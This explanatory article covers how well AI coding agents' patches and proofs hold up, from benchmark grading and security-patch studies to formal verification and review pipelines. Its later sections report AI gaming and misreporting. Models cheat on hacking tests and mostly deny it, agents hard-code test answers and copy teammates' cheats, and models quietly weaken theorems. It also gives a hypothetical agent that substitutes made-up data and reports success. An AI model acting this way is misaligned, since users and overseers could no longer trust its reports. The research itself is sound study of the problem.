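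Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. It showed the maintainers 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. That is far fewer than OpenAI's audit might suggest, but METR's check was small, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that models often failed.

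Maintainers in METR's study could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are failures of correctness, so the result doesn't mean that half of the fixes don't work. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the complaints shifted towards style, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

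The agents had only one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The changes were also small, since the developers' own fixes for these tasks averaged about 17 lines. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, and all five models are now out of date. The study is still useful mainly for estimating how much to discount benchmark scores from that period.

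Reviewing patches by hand takes a lot of work, and researchers at Google have tried to reduce it. In the method of Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a language model drafts a list of criteria for each bug, a person reviews the list once, and a model then judges every patch against it. People therefore spend their effort defining a correct fix instead of checking each patch. In the page count example, the person would have to add a criterion for the empty shop.

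### Choosing among several patches

An agent that writes a wrong patch on one attempt may write a correct one on the next, so it can help to generate several patches and choose one. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, tried this at Fujitsu with a version of the freely downloadable model Qwen3.5. The version has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small enough to run on a company's own machines. The agent solved 374 of the 500 tasks (74.8%) in SWE-bench Verified, which ranked it twelfth among 135 systems in April 2026 and first among those with downloadable models.

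The agent attempted each task eight times, each time writing a patch, tests to reveal the bug and tests to protect existing behaviour. The system ran every attempt's tests on every patch, without using the benchmark's hidden tests. For each attempt's tests, a patch earned 0.3 times the share of bug-revealing tests it passed plus 0.7 times the share of protective tests it passed, and its score was the average over all eight attempts. The protective tests count for more because the team considers a silent regression the more serious mistake.

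Suppose three runs had produced patches A, B and C for the page count. Each run has a test with 30 items to reveal the bug and one with 25 items to check that the patch doesn't break what already works. Run B adds another test of each kind, with 40 items and 31 items respectively. Run C adds a test that an empty shop still has one page, as it did before the repair.

Patch A fails only the test with 40 items. It scores 1 on the tests from runs A and C and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.85 on those from run B, so its average is 0.95. Patch B fails only the test of the empty shop. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on the tests from run C and 1 on the others, so its average is about 0.88. Patch C passes every test and wins with a score of 1.

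The overfitted patch A therefore finishes ahead of patch B, even though B may be exactly what the owner wants. If run C had not tested the empty shop, B and C would have tied at 1, and the system would have picked B because it breaks ties in favour of the shorter patch. Such ties occurred in 304 of the 495 tasks for which the Fujitsu experiment had records. One run's guess or a patch's length can thus decide which patch the system picks, even when the right choice depends on what the owner wants.

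Still, choosing among patches from several runs raised the share of tasks solved from an average of 67.7% for a single run to 75.2% for the combined system. The 75.2% comes from the team's own grading, which counted two more tasks as solved than the official grader did. When the system evaluated each patch using only tests from the same run, it solved an estimated 69.2%, barely better than a single run. This is probably because a run that gets the bug wrong repeats the mistake in its tests.

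At least one of the eight runs solved the task in 81.6% of cases, so choosing a correct patch whenever one existed would have raised the score by another six or seven percentage points. For the remaining 92 tasks, all eight patches were wrong. The agent had little trouble editing the code. In 115 of its 126 failures, the patch applied cleanly but did not pass the tests for the bug. Only six failures were regressions.

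The same system solved 41 of 128 tasks (32%) on the Java section of a benchmark called Multi-SWE-bench, placing fourth out of 42. Part of the drop came from one project, Logstash, which supplied 38 of the tasks. The agent solved none of them, and other systems had solved only six between them. On the remaining 90 tasks the agent solved about 46%, still far below its Python score. The Java section also had problems with running its tests, and Bahrami and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the language and the test setup. The Python score could also be too high, because it comes from Verified, whose answers models may have memorised. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

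### Security patches that pass every check

A patch that only seems to work is especially risky for security flaws, because an attacker will look for the input it missed. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports how often coding agents produce such patches. The team, from Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent and model on each of 63 crashes from the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers had created the vulnerabilities for the competition. Every agent received the code, the crash record and an input that triggered the crash, and had up to three attempts.

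After each attempt, a program checked that the patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The team then reviewed the patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% of those that passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the agent. The best agents fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes correctly, or 71%. In an earlier study of the same crashes, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 33, or 52%.

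Among the 145 wrong patches that had passed the checks, the most common problem was a change to the program's normal behaviour, which reviewers recorded 55 times. For example, a patch might add a sensible check but also return from the function early, skipping work that should still happen. In 38 cases the patch treated a symptom, as when an agent enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overran it. In 28 the patch added a check in the right place, but the check was too weak. A single patch could have several of these problems. Patch A in the shop has the first two, since it breaks the count at other page sizes and hides the complaint about 30 items.

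Team Atlanta also had a language model compare candidate patches from several agents and pick one, without knowing which were correct. Its picks usually matched or beat the best single agent's patches, and choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. Correct patches tended to stand out because the wrong ones often added redundant checks or touched unrelated code. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents could be due to chance.

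### The FLAWED study

The least encouraging results come from the password manager company 1Password, whose new research unit published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* in August 2026. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". The study, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software: the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

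All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers also required that the maintainers had already published a fix involving several files, functions or paths through the code. They judged the models' patches against that fix.

The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the versions that their makers offer for security work. Each model worked in three ways: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring the problem freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts that varied in style, completeness and accuracy. Twenty attempts at each combination gave 540 patches per model for each vulnerability, and 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 patches for which the model seemed to have looked up the published fix.

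The study sorted the remaining 6,080 patches into five outcomes. The first two figures come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the third from Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026), and the last two from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

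| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open in at least one way | 49.3% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67% because the models were probably familiar with these well-known projects (Tarre, 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*).

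In most of the failures, the model was given an example of how to exploit the flaw, blocked that example, and missed other ways to exploit the same flaw. Some patches rejected valid input along with malicious input, which ordinary users would notice. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, meaning that they blocked access to dangerous code without making it safe, so an attacker who found another way to reach it could still exploit it. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that only 17% of the patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

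The quality of the patches depended heavily on the guidance the models received. With carefully checked information about the cause and the fix, 31% of the patches were clean. On a looser count of successful fixes, Underhill reported 65.0% with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The models often followed a wrong instruction even when the results of their own runs contradicted it. The previous section described the same weakness in models that wrote a bad test and then patched in the wrong direction, but here the mistake came from the guidance. An engineer who passes on a hunch about the cause may therefore get a worse patch than one who gives the model only the symptoms.

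### What the 26% can and cannot support

Six vulnerabilities are a small sample, and the researchers picked them because their fixes were complicated. The rate of clean fixes varied considerably among the six. The average is less precise than the large number of patches suggests, because 1,080 attempts at one vulnerability provide much more information about that vulnerability than about others. Team Atlanta's best agents got 71% on 63 cases chosen for variety rather than difficulty. Those agents also had an input that reproduced the crash and could try again when a check failed. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that 26% is a poor estimate for vulnerabilities in general.

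The test conditions may also have held the models back. The study used the tools' default settings and limited spending, and an average attempt, including validation, cost $2.11 for ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 for Opus 4.8. After criticism, 1Password conceded in an October revision that these constraints may have limited the models. Anthropic advised the company to verify patches by running them, instead of only inspecting the code, and to keep experts as the final reviewers. A company testing how good machine-written patches can get would spend much more than three dollars on a Linux kernel vulnerability.

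1Password has a commercial interest in the subject, and the study launched its research unit, but the company published all 6,480 patches and the software that produced them, so outsiders can check its work. A hostile critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), relies largely on the paper's account of its weaknesses. It mainly criticizes the grading. ChatGPT and Claude graded their own patches and each other's, and according to the critique, the paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

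The critique also points out a flaw in the grading standard that the researchers had found themselves and described in the paper. The Linux maintainers' first fix contained a small counting error, which they corrected in their next change, but the graders used the uncorrected version as their model answer. Of 783 patches for that vulnerability, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught 24 of those. On the Chrome vulnerability, the graders passed many patches that only moved the fault elsewhere.

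These examples cast doubt on the 26% figure, and mostly suggest it is too high. If the graders had counted all 224 of the missed Linux patches as clean fixes, correcting those grades would lower the overall rate from 26.0% to about 22%. But with a third of the grades wrong, some errors may go the other way, so the true rate could be above or below 26%. The fifty-point gap between accurate and wrong guidance is more reliable because, even according to the critique, grading errors alone are unlikely to explain it.

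The models are also no longer the best available. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the researchers did not test Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which their makers describe as much stronger at security work. In Team Atlanta's comparison, the best result on the same 63 crashes rose by 19 points between a 2025 model and those of early 2026. A gain of that size would still leave most of 1Password's cases without a clean fix, though results on hard cases may not improve at the same rate as results on a mixed set.

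The study has no human baseline, which matters most for the claim that machines could replace engineers. The Linux maintainers made a mistake in their first fix, and flyingpenguin describes the same thing happening in a second project. Two cases are too few to estimate how often experts get such patches right on the first attempt. Measuring that would require engineers to patch the same six vulnerabilities, with the same mix of right and wrong guidance, and reviewers who do not know which patches came from a machine.

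## Proving that a program has no bugs of a given kind

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that covers every input, whereas testing, fuzzing and code review each cover only a sample of what a program might do. An engineer writes the specification in formal logic and also needs a model, in the same logic, of what each instruction does to the computer's numbers and memory. The proof shows that the program always meets the specification if it runs as the model describes. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to judge a proof that somebody has already found.

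People do this work in tools called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Each has its own language and checker.

### A proof for the page count

In Lean, a specification for the shop's function could look like this:

```
theorem pages_correct (n size : Nat) (h : 0 < size) :
    n ≤ pages n size * size ∧ ∀ q, n ≤ q * size → pages n size ≤ q
```

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every". The theorem covers any number of items and any page size above 0. The part before ∧ requires the pages to hold all the items, and the part after it requires the answer to be the smallest number of pages that can.

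The repaired function returns p = (n + size − 1) // size. By the definition of division rounded down, p × size ≤ n + size − 1 < (p + 1) × size. Subtracting size from all three parts gives

(p − 1) × size ≤ n − 1 < p × size.

Since these are whole numbers, the right-hand inequality means n ≤ p × size, so the pages hold every item. The left-hand inequality means p − 1 pages hold fewer than n items, so fewer than p pages are not enough. This completes the proof, which covers infinitely many inputs.

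With the original function, p = n // size + 1, the same reasoning shows only that (p − 1) × size ≤ n. The proof needs (p − 1) × size ≤ n − 1, because p − 1 pages must be too few to hold n items. If a programmer wrote n − 1 anyway, the checker would report an error, since that line doesn't follow from the one before. With 30 items at 10 to a page, p is 4, but three pages hold all 30 items.

### The model and the machine

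The proof treats n and size as whole numbers with no upper limit. Python's whole numbers work this way as long as the computer has enough memory, but Java's ordinary whole numbers have 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a Java version of the repaired function receives that many items, at 10 to a page, the sum n + size − 1 is 2,147,483,656, which doesn't fit, so Java wraps it round to −2,147,483,640. The function then divides this by 10 and returns −214,748,364 pages instead of 214,748,365.

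The proof is still valid, but only for a machine with integers of unlimited size. If the engineer switches to a model of 32-bit arithmetic, the proof also requires n + size − 1 to be at most 2,147,483,647, which can't be proved because it is false for some inputs. The engineer can add a condition to the specification that n is at most 2,147,483,648 − size, which the rest of the website's code must then satisfy. Alternatively, the function can compute n // size and add 1 only if there is a remainder. That result never exceeds n, so it always fits. The overflow wouldn't happen in a shop, because no shop lists two billion products, but it matters in code that reads files or network messages, where an attacker can often choose the numbers.

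Formal models also differ from machines in less obvious ways. Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0, whereas a Python program stops with an error. So a theorem about page sizes of 0 could be true in Lean but wrong about the website.

A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof takes for granted. This includes the model, the specification, the checker and, if the proof is about source code, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions. The checker is probably the safest of these. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The software around the checker is less safe. When a programmer fuzzed a formally verified version of the compression library zlib, the fuzzer found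 a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run.

### The old cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009 it had about 8,700 lines of C. Proving that the code meets its specification took 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle and 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that each line of the program took 23 lines of proof and half a working day. He guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

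*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes from limited data that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length. The seL4 team thought it could repeat its work in 8 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, roughly 4,000 times as many as seL4, so by this rule it would need 16 million times the effort, or 128 million person-years. The rule rests mainly on seL4 and may not hold for other software, but even a thousandth of the estimated effort would be too much for human experts.

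Kleppmann argues that formal verification is rarely used because, for most software, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly since users rather than developers suffer most of the damage. In December 2025 he argued that language models were about to change this by making proofs much cheaper. AI also increases the need for proofs, since people cannot carefully review all the code that models write. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct, and imagines that people will eventually stop reading the code, just as few people now read the machine code a compiler produces. He expected full automation within a few years and thought that programmers' habits would then limit the use of verification more than the technology would.

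In 2025, an expert still had to guide the model. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, describes an attempt to put an old research paper about concurrent programs into Lean. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote nearly all of the code, but the expert suspected that working by hand would have been faster. The agent occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later built on it, which took a long time to untangle.

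*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the researcher who guided the model several months. The model had that earlier proof to imitate, and the researcher told it which part to tackle next and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. In February 2026 the startup Theorem reported a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean. It took about two person-days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Both cases were favourable because the model was adapting existing work, but Theorem's speed-up was in the hundreds, so harder proofs could see a much smaller one and still save a lot of effort.

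### 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem tried the approach on software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

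The specifications were much easier to write because the chosen projects already had fuzz tests. For each test's entry point, the small driver that feeds data into the library, Claude wrote a theorem stating that the driver does not crash on any input that meets certain conditions. A fuzzer can try only some of those inputs. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked the proofs.

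The proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4, and a typical one had around 600,000. They establish much less, showing only that a program doesn't crash, while the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. Engineers have to trust the theorems and the model of the machine, but the length matters little to them because they don't have to read the proofs.

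Attempts to prove a false theorem also uncovered bugs, because the proof got stuck at the input that caused the crash. РБК-Украина's Russian-language report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") puts the number of bugs in the hundreds. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, which may be why nobody had found it. Another allowed a program to write outside its memory during decompression when a counter fell below zero. There was also a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

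If a vulnerability consists of a crash, one of those new proofs for the patched program shows that every route to it is closed, within the theorem's conditions. 1Password's graders had to guess whether a patch had closed them all. The proof doesn't show that the patch preserved the program's normal behaviour, and changing that behaviour was the most common fault in the patches that Team Atlanta rejected.

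### What "no crash" leaves out

The original page-count function, which is wrong for 30 items, would pass this kind of verification. Written in C, it would normally compile to little more than a division and an addition. On RISC-V, the open processor design the project used, neither instruction can stop the program, and dividing by 0 gives −1. Claude could therefore prove that the function never crashes, even though it would still give the shop an empty fourth page.

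The proof would not carry over to the x86 processors in most servers and laptops, where dividing by 0 does stop the program. A proof that the RISC-V version of a library never crashes is still good evidence about the x86 version, because most memory errors would occur in both, but it doesn't prove that the x86 version never crashes.

Anthropic acknowledged that verified software can still have bugs, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The programs also had to be single-threaded (doing one thing at a time) and statically linked (with all the library code they need copied into one file). The proofs used a model of Linux, so a bug in the real Linux, or a difference between it and the model, could still make a verified program fail.

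Other teams have begun to work on the processor problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a whole run of a statically linked 64-bit x86 program under Linux. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but a proof about the finished machine code has the large advantage of not depending on the compiler being correct. One model of the processor also works for programs written in many languages.

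A Google team went further and proved properties that a program could violate without crashing. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the Arm machine code of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal chat app. They proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. They also proved that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

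The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the total, but three times the length of seL4's C code. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved version. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents flagged one percent of the codebase for people to review. Cryptography suits this approach because cryptographers had already described precisely what Signal should guarantee, and most programs have no such description.

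### A true theorem about the wrong thing

Suppose an agent has to write its own specification for the page count and includes only the first half, that the pages must hold every item. Lean would accept a proof that the original function meets this specification for every input, because whenever the function is wrong, it returns one page too many. Lean would also accept a proof for a function that returns n, which gives each product its own page.

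*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) divides such failures into those where a model misrepresents the code and those where a specification misrepresents what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to put one of Anthropic's own software kits into formal logic, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this and don't doubt that AI proofs find bugs, but they point out that it doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?"

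One example of a misrepresented program is etcd, a database whose servers follow a published method called Raft to agree on the order of events. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd's code, it produced more or less the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax and around 46% for matching the real code. One safeguard that takes little effort is to compile the formal description into a program and use a fuzzer to compare it with the original. This isn't a proof, but it would have exposed the 32-bit page count if the inputs included very large numbers.

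Tolmach and Klaus give an example of a faulty specification from a benchmark that deliberately gave models false statements to formalise. One was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The model wrote the statement in Lean but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable even though the checker worked correctly.

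An equivalent mistake in the shop would be a theorem about page sizes that are both above 0 and below 0. A reader would spot that contradiction within one line, but might miss one between two conditions a thousand lines apart. In another experiment that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5% expressed what they were supposed to. Asking a second model to look for the mistakes helps only partly. In one study, models checking program specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

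*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Google's system prevents this by locking the approved specification in advance, and any team could do the same. But a locked specification can still be wrong. The page-count theorem would still require 0 pages for an empty shop, even if the owner wants something else.

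### Software without bugs

The strongest claim, that machines will deliver software without bugs, now has serious supporters. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, a startup that builds AI for verifying software, sees the recent solutions of famous mathematical problems as a sign that this is coming. "We can apply the same formal methods to verifying software," he told Metz of The New York Times. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that finding bugs faster can't make software safe, because an attacker needs only one bug that the defender missed. For a critical component, it argues, a proof can end the need for further patches.

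These arguments are strongest when the property is easy to state and the component is small. Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and the rule against them is the same for nearly every program. A proof that a program never reads or writes outside its memory would remove that whole class of errors. This would be a great improvement, but the program could still have many other bugs.

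Mathematics also differs from software in a way that weakens Barrett's comparison. The Riemann hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859, and everyone agrees on what a proof of it should prove, but an application has no precise statement of what it should do until somebody writes one. Metz adds that even a verified application may behave in unexpected ways, because its designers cannot foresee everything people will do with it.

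Will Wilson, who runs the software testing company Antithesis, objects that a proof protects against neither failing hardware nor users' mistakes, Inc. Russia reports. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson has a product to sell, but so do verification startups such as &Truth, which has raised $70 million. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein have less reason to play down formal proofs, since they worked on seL4 and run the verification company Proofcraft. They warn that specifications written by AI may give developers a false sense of security.

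The word "verified" already causes this kind of trouble. In February 2026, Symbolic Software described a bug in libcrux, a cryptography library that the company Cryspen had formally verified (*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, 2026). The bug was in a low-level layer that the proofs did not cover, but it made the library produce wrong results. Symbolic Software argued that the distinction between verified and unverified code means nothing to people whose systems were affected. It disclosed five vulnerabilities across Cryspen's libraries, according to its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that the guarantees of verified code need precise documentation and that Cryspen had started to revise its own.

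Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the term "formally verified software" and speak instead of verifying certain properties of a program. He is optimistic about formal verification and thinks AI has already made it mainstream, but he worries about the volume. When experts spent years on a proof, others could assume they had chosen a worthwhile theorem, and reviewers studied the result closely. Even then, he notes, highly regarded systems such as seL4 turned out to have bugs. AI has multiplied the number of "verified" programs by perhaps a thousand, and nobody can read all their specifications with the same care, whereas a person can easily check a bug report.

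Keles also doubts that some parts of software have a single notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state exactly what an engine should do, but whether a seat is good depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. In the shop, a theorem can settle how many pages there are, but not whether customers would rather scroll through one long page.

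For programs that run across a network, the rules are often clear but the proof is hard. When two customers buy the last mug at the same moment, the rule that the shop must not sell it twice fits in one line. But a proof has to cover every order in which the servers' steps can occur, which proofs of single-threaded programs don't do. Multi-core software poses a similar problem, and the multi-core version of seL4 was still unverified, for lack of good methods, when *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* appeared. Some of these methods now exist, and a 2026 proof covers xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a modelled machine with eight processor cores.

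Requirements also change after the proof is finished. Each new feature may break the old proof or require a new specification, which has long discouraged companies from verifying software that they update often. Apple has verified a cryptography library, but according to Inc. Russia its specialists have to be conservative about updates because the audits take so long. Agents could shorten this work by repairing proofs. In Anthropic's project, Claude had to repair the proof each time it fixed a bug, although the specification stayed the same. If the shop's owner decides that an empty shop should have one page, the theorem has to specify the smallest number of pages that is at least 1 and holds all the items. An agent could make that change and prove the new version within minutes, but somebody would have to tell it about the owner's decision.

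## Who checks the machine's work

An agent that repairs the page count can also write the tests, run them and approve the change. If it wrongly assumes that every product list ends with a partly filled page, it might write `n // size + 1` and a test that expects 4 pages for 30 items, and the test would pass. The agent would probably find nothing wrong when reviewing its work, because the code and the test contain the same mistake and therefore match.

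An independent check has to start from something other than the machine's own work, such as a customer's complaint, an older test or a rule from somebody who understood the task correctly. A proof checker independently verifies the steps of a proof, but not whether it was the right theorem to prove. In Fujitsu's experiment, tests from the run that produced a patch were almost no help in judging it, but tests from other runs did help.

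### Passing the test without doing the task

The way models learn is another reason for outside checks. They get much of their coding skill by practising on tasks that a program can grade, which is why Karpathy expects such fast progress on these tasks. But an agent that hard-codes the answer for 30 items, like the overfitted patch A, gets the same reward as one that repairs the formula, so training can strengthen either behaviour. Researchers call the shortcut reward hacking, which Vaid (2026) defines in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* as passing by exploiting flaws in the grading.

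A patch like A may also result from an honest failure to see the general rule. Vaid counts code as cheating if it names particular test inputs, breaks the stated rules by adjusting a value to pass a test, or modifies the test file. Vaid counts a general formula that happens to fit the tests as honest.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden "flag" without leaving a permitted area. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that monitored the runs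 may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, AISI found that training methods substantially affect how much a model cheats, so cheating isn't simply a by-product of ability.

A newer model doesn't necessarily cheat less. The Next Web reports a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. The institute's tests don't show how often a model cheats in daily work. Even at a rate of 1%, a team that merged a thousand agent-written changes a day would get about ten that involved cheating.

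An agent can also mislead its user without changing any tests, by leaving out something the user needs to know. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to try the page-count function on the shop's real product list. The agent can't find the file, so it makes up a list of 25 items and reports that the function works, without mentioning the substitution. The function does work for those 25 items, but the engineer has no reason to suspect that the agent never tried the real list.

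### Agents that copy a cheat

Many companies now use teams of agents that read one another's work. Vaid tested how cheating spreads in such teams by giving them programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass every test. In the shop example, the test file would expect 4 pages for 30 items. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that treated test inputs specially, and to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

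Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without that sentence, agents with an empty team record cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment that changed only the label, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

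Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a faulty test that no correct solution can pass. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

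Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The tests in these experiments were impossible to pass honestly, unlike most tests in ordinary projects. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that faulty tests are common enough to matter. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another experiment in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

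### A review process run mostly by machines

Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that traditional code review worked because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Reading one another's changes also taught the team how the system fitted together. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. In Anthropic's main code repository, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, or one every three seconds.

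Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post with Osmani as a co-author, describes how one Anthropic team copes. The team keeps Claude Code in a separate repository, and Claude writes about 90% of the code. A typical change goes through these stages:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build. Another agent then reviews the change in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it.
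2. Automatic checks test the change on the supported platforms. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. The author sees only findings with enough votes.
4. A separate automated review looks for security flaws. Open findings from either review block the merge.
5. A classifier, a program that sorts changes into categories, sets a risk tier. The tier determines how many people must approve.
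6. A merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the code and reruns the checks, because two changes that work separately may fail together.
7. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, usually with the change behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Customers get it in stages.
8. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, release a fix or restore the old code.

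@IT lists what falls into each tier:

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

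Fixing the page count would probably be an ordinary product change, so one person would have to approve it. The earlier stages can check the arithmetic, so that person can focus on what happens when the shop is empty. If nobody considers that case, Anthropic's staff could still catch the mistake, because under its arrangement they would see the blank page before customers did.

### How well the process works

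From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). So although the average change became safer, users may not have met fewer faults.

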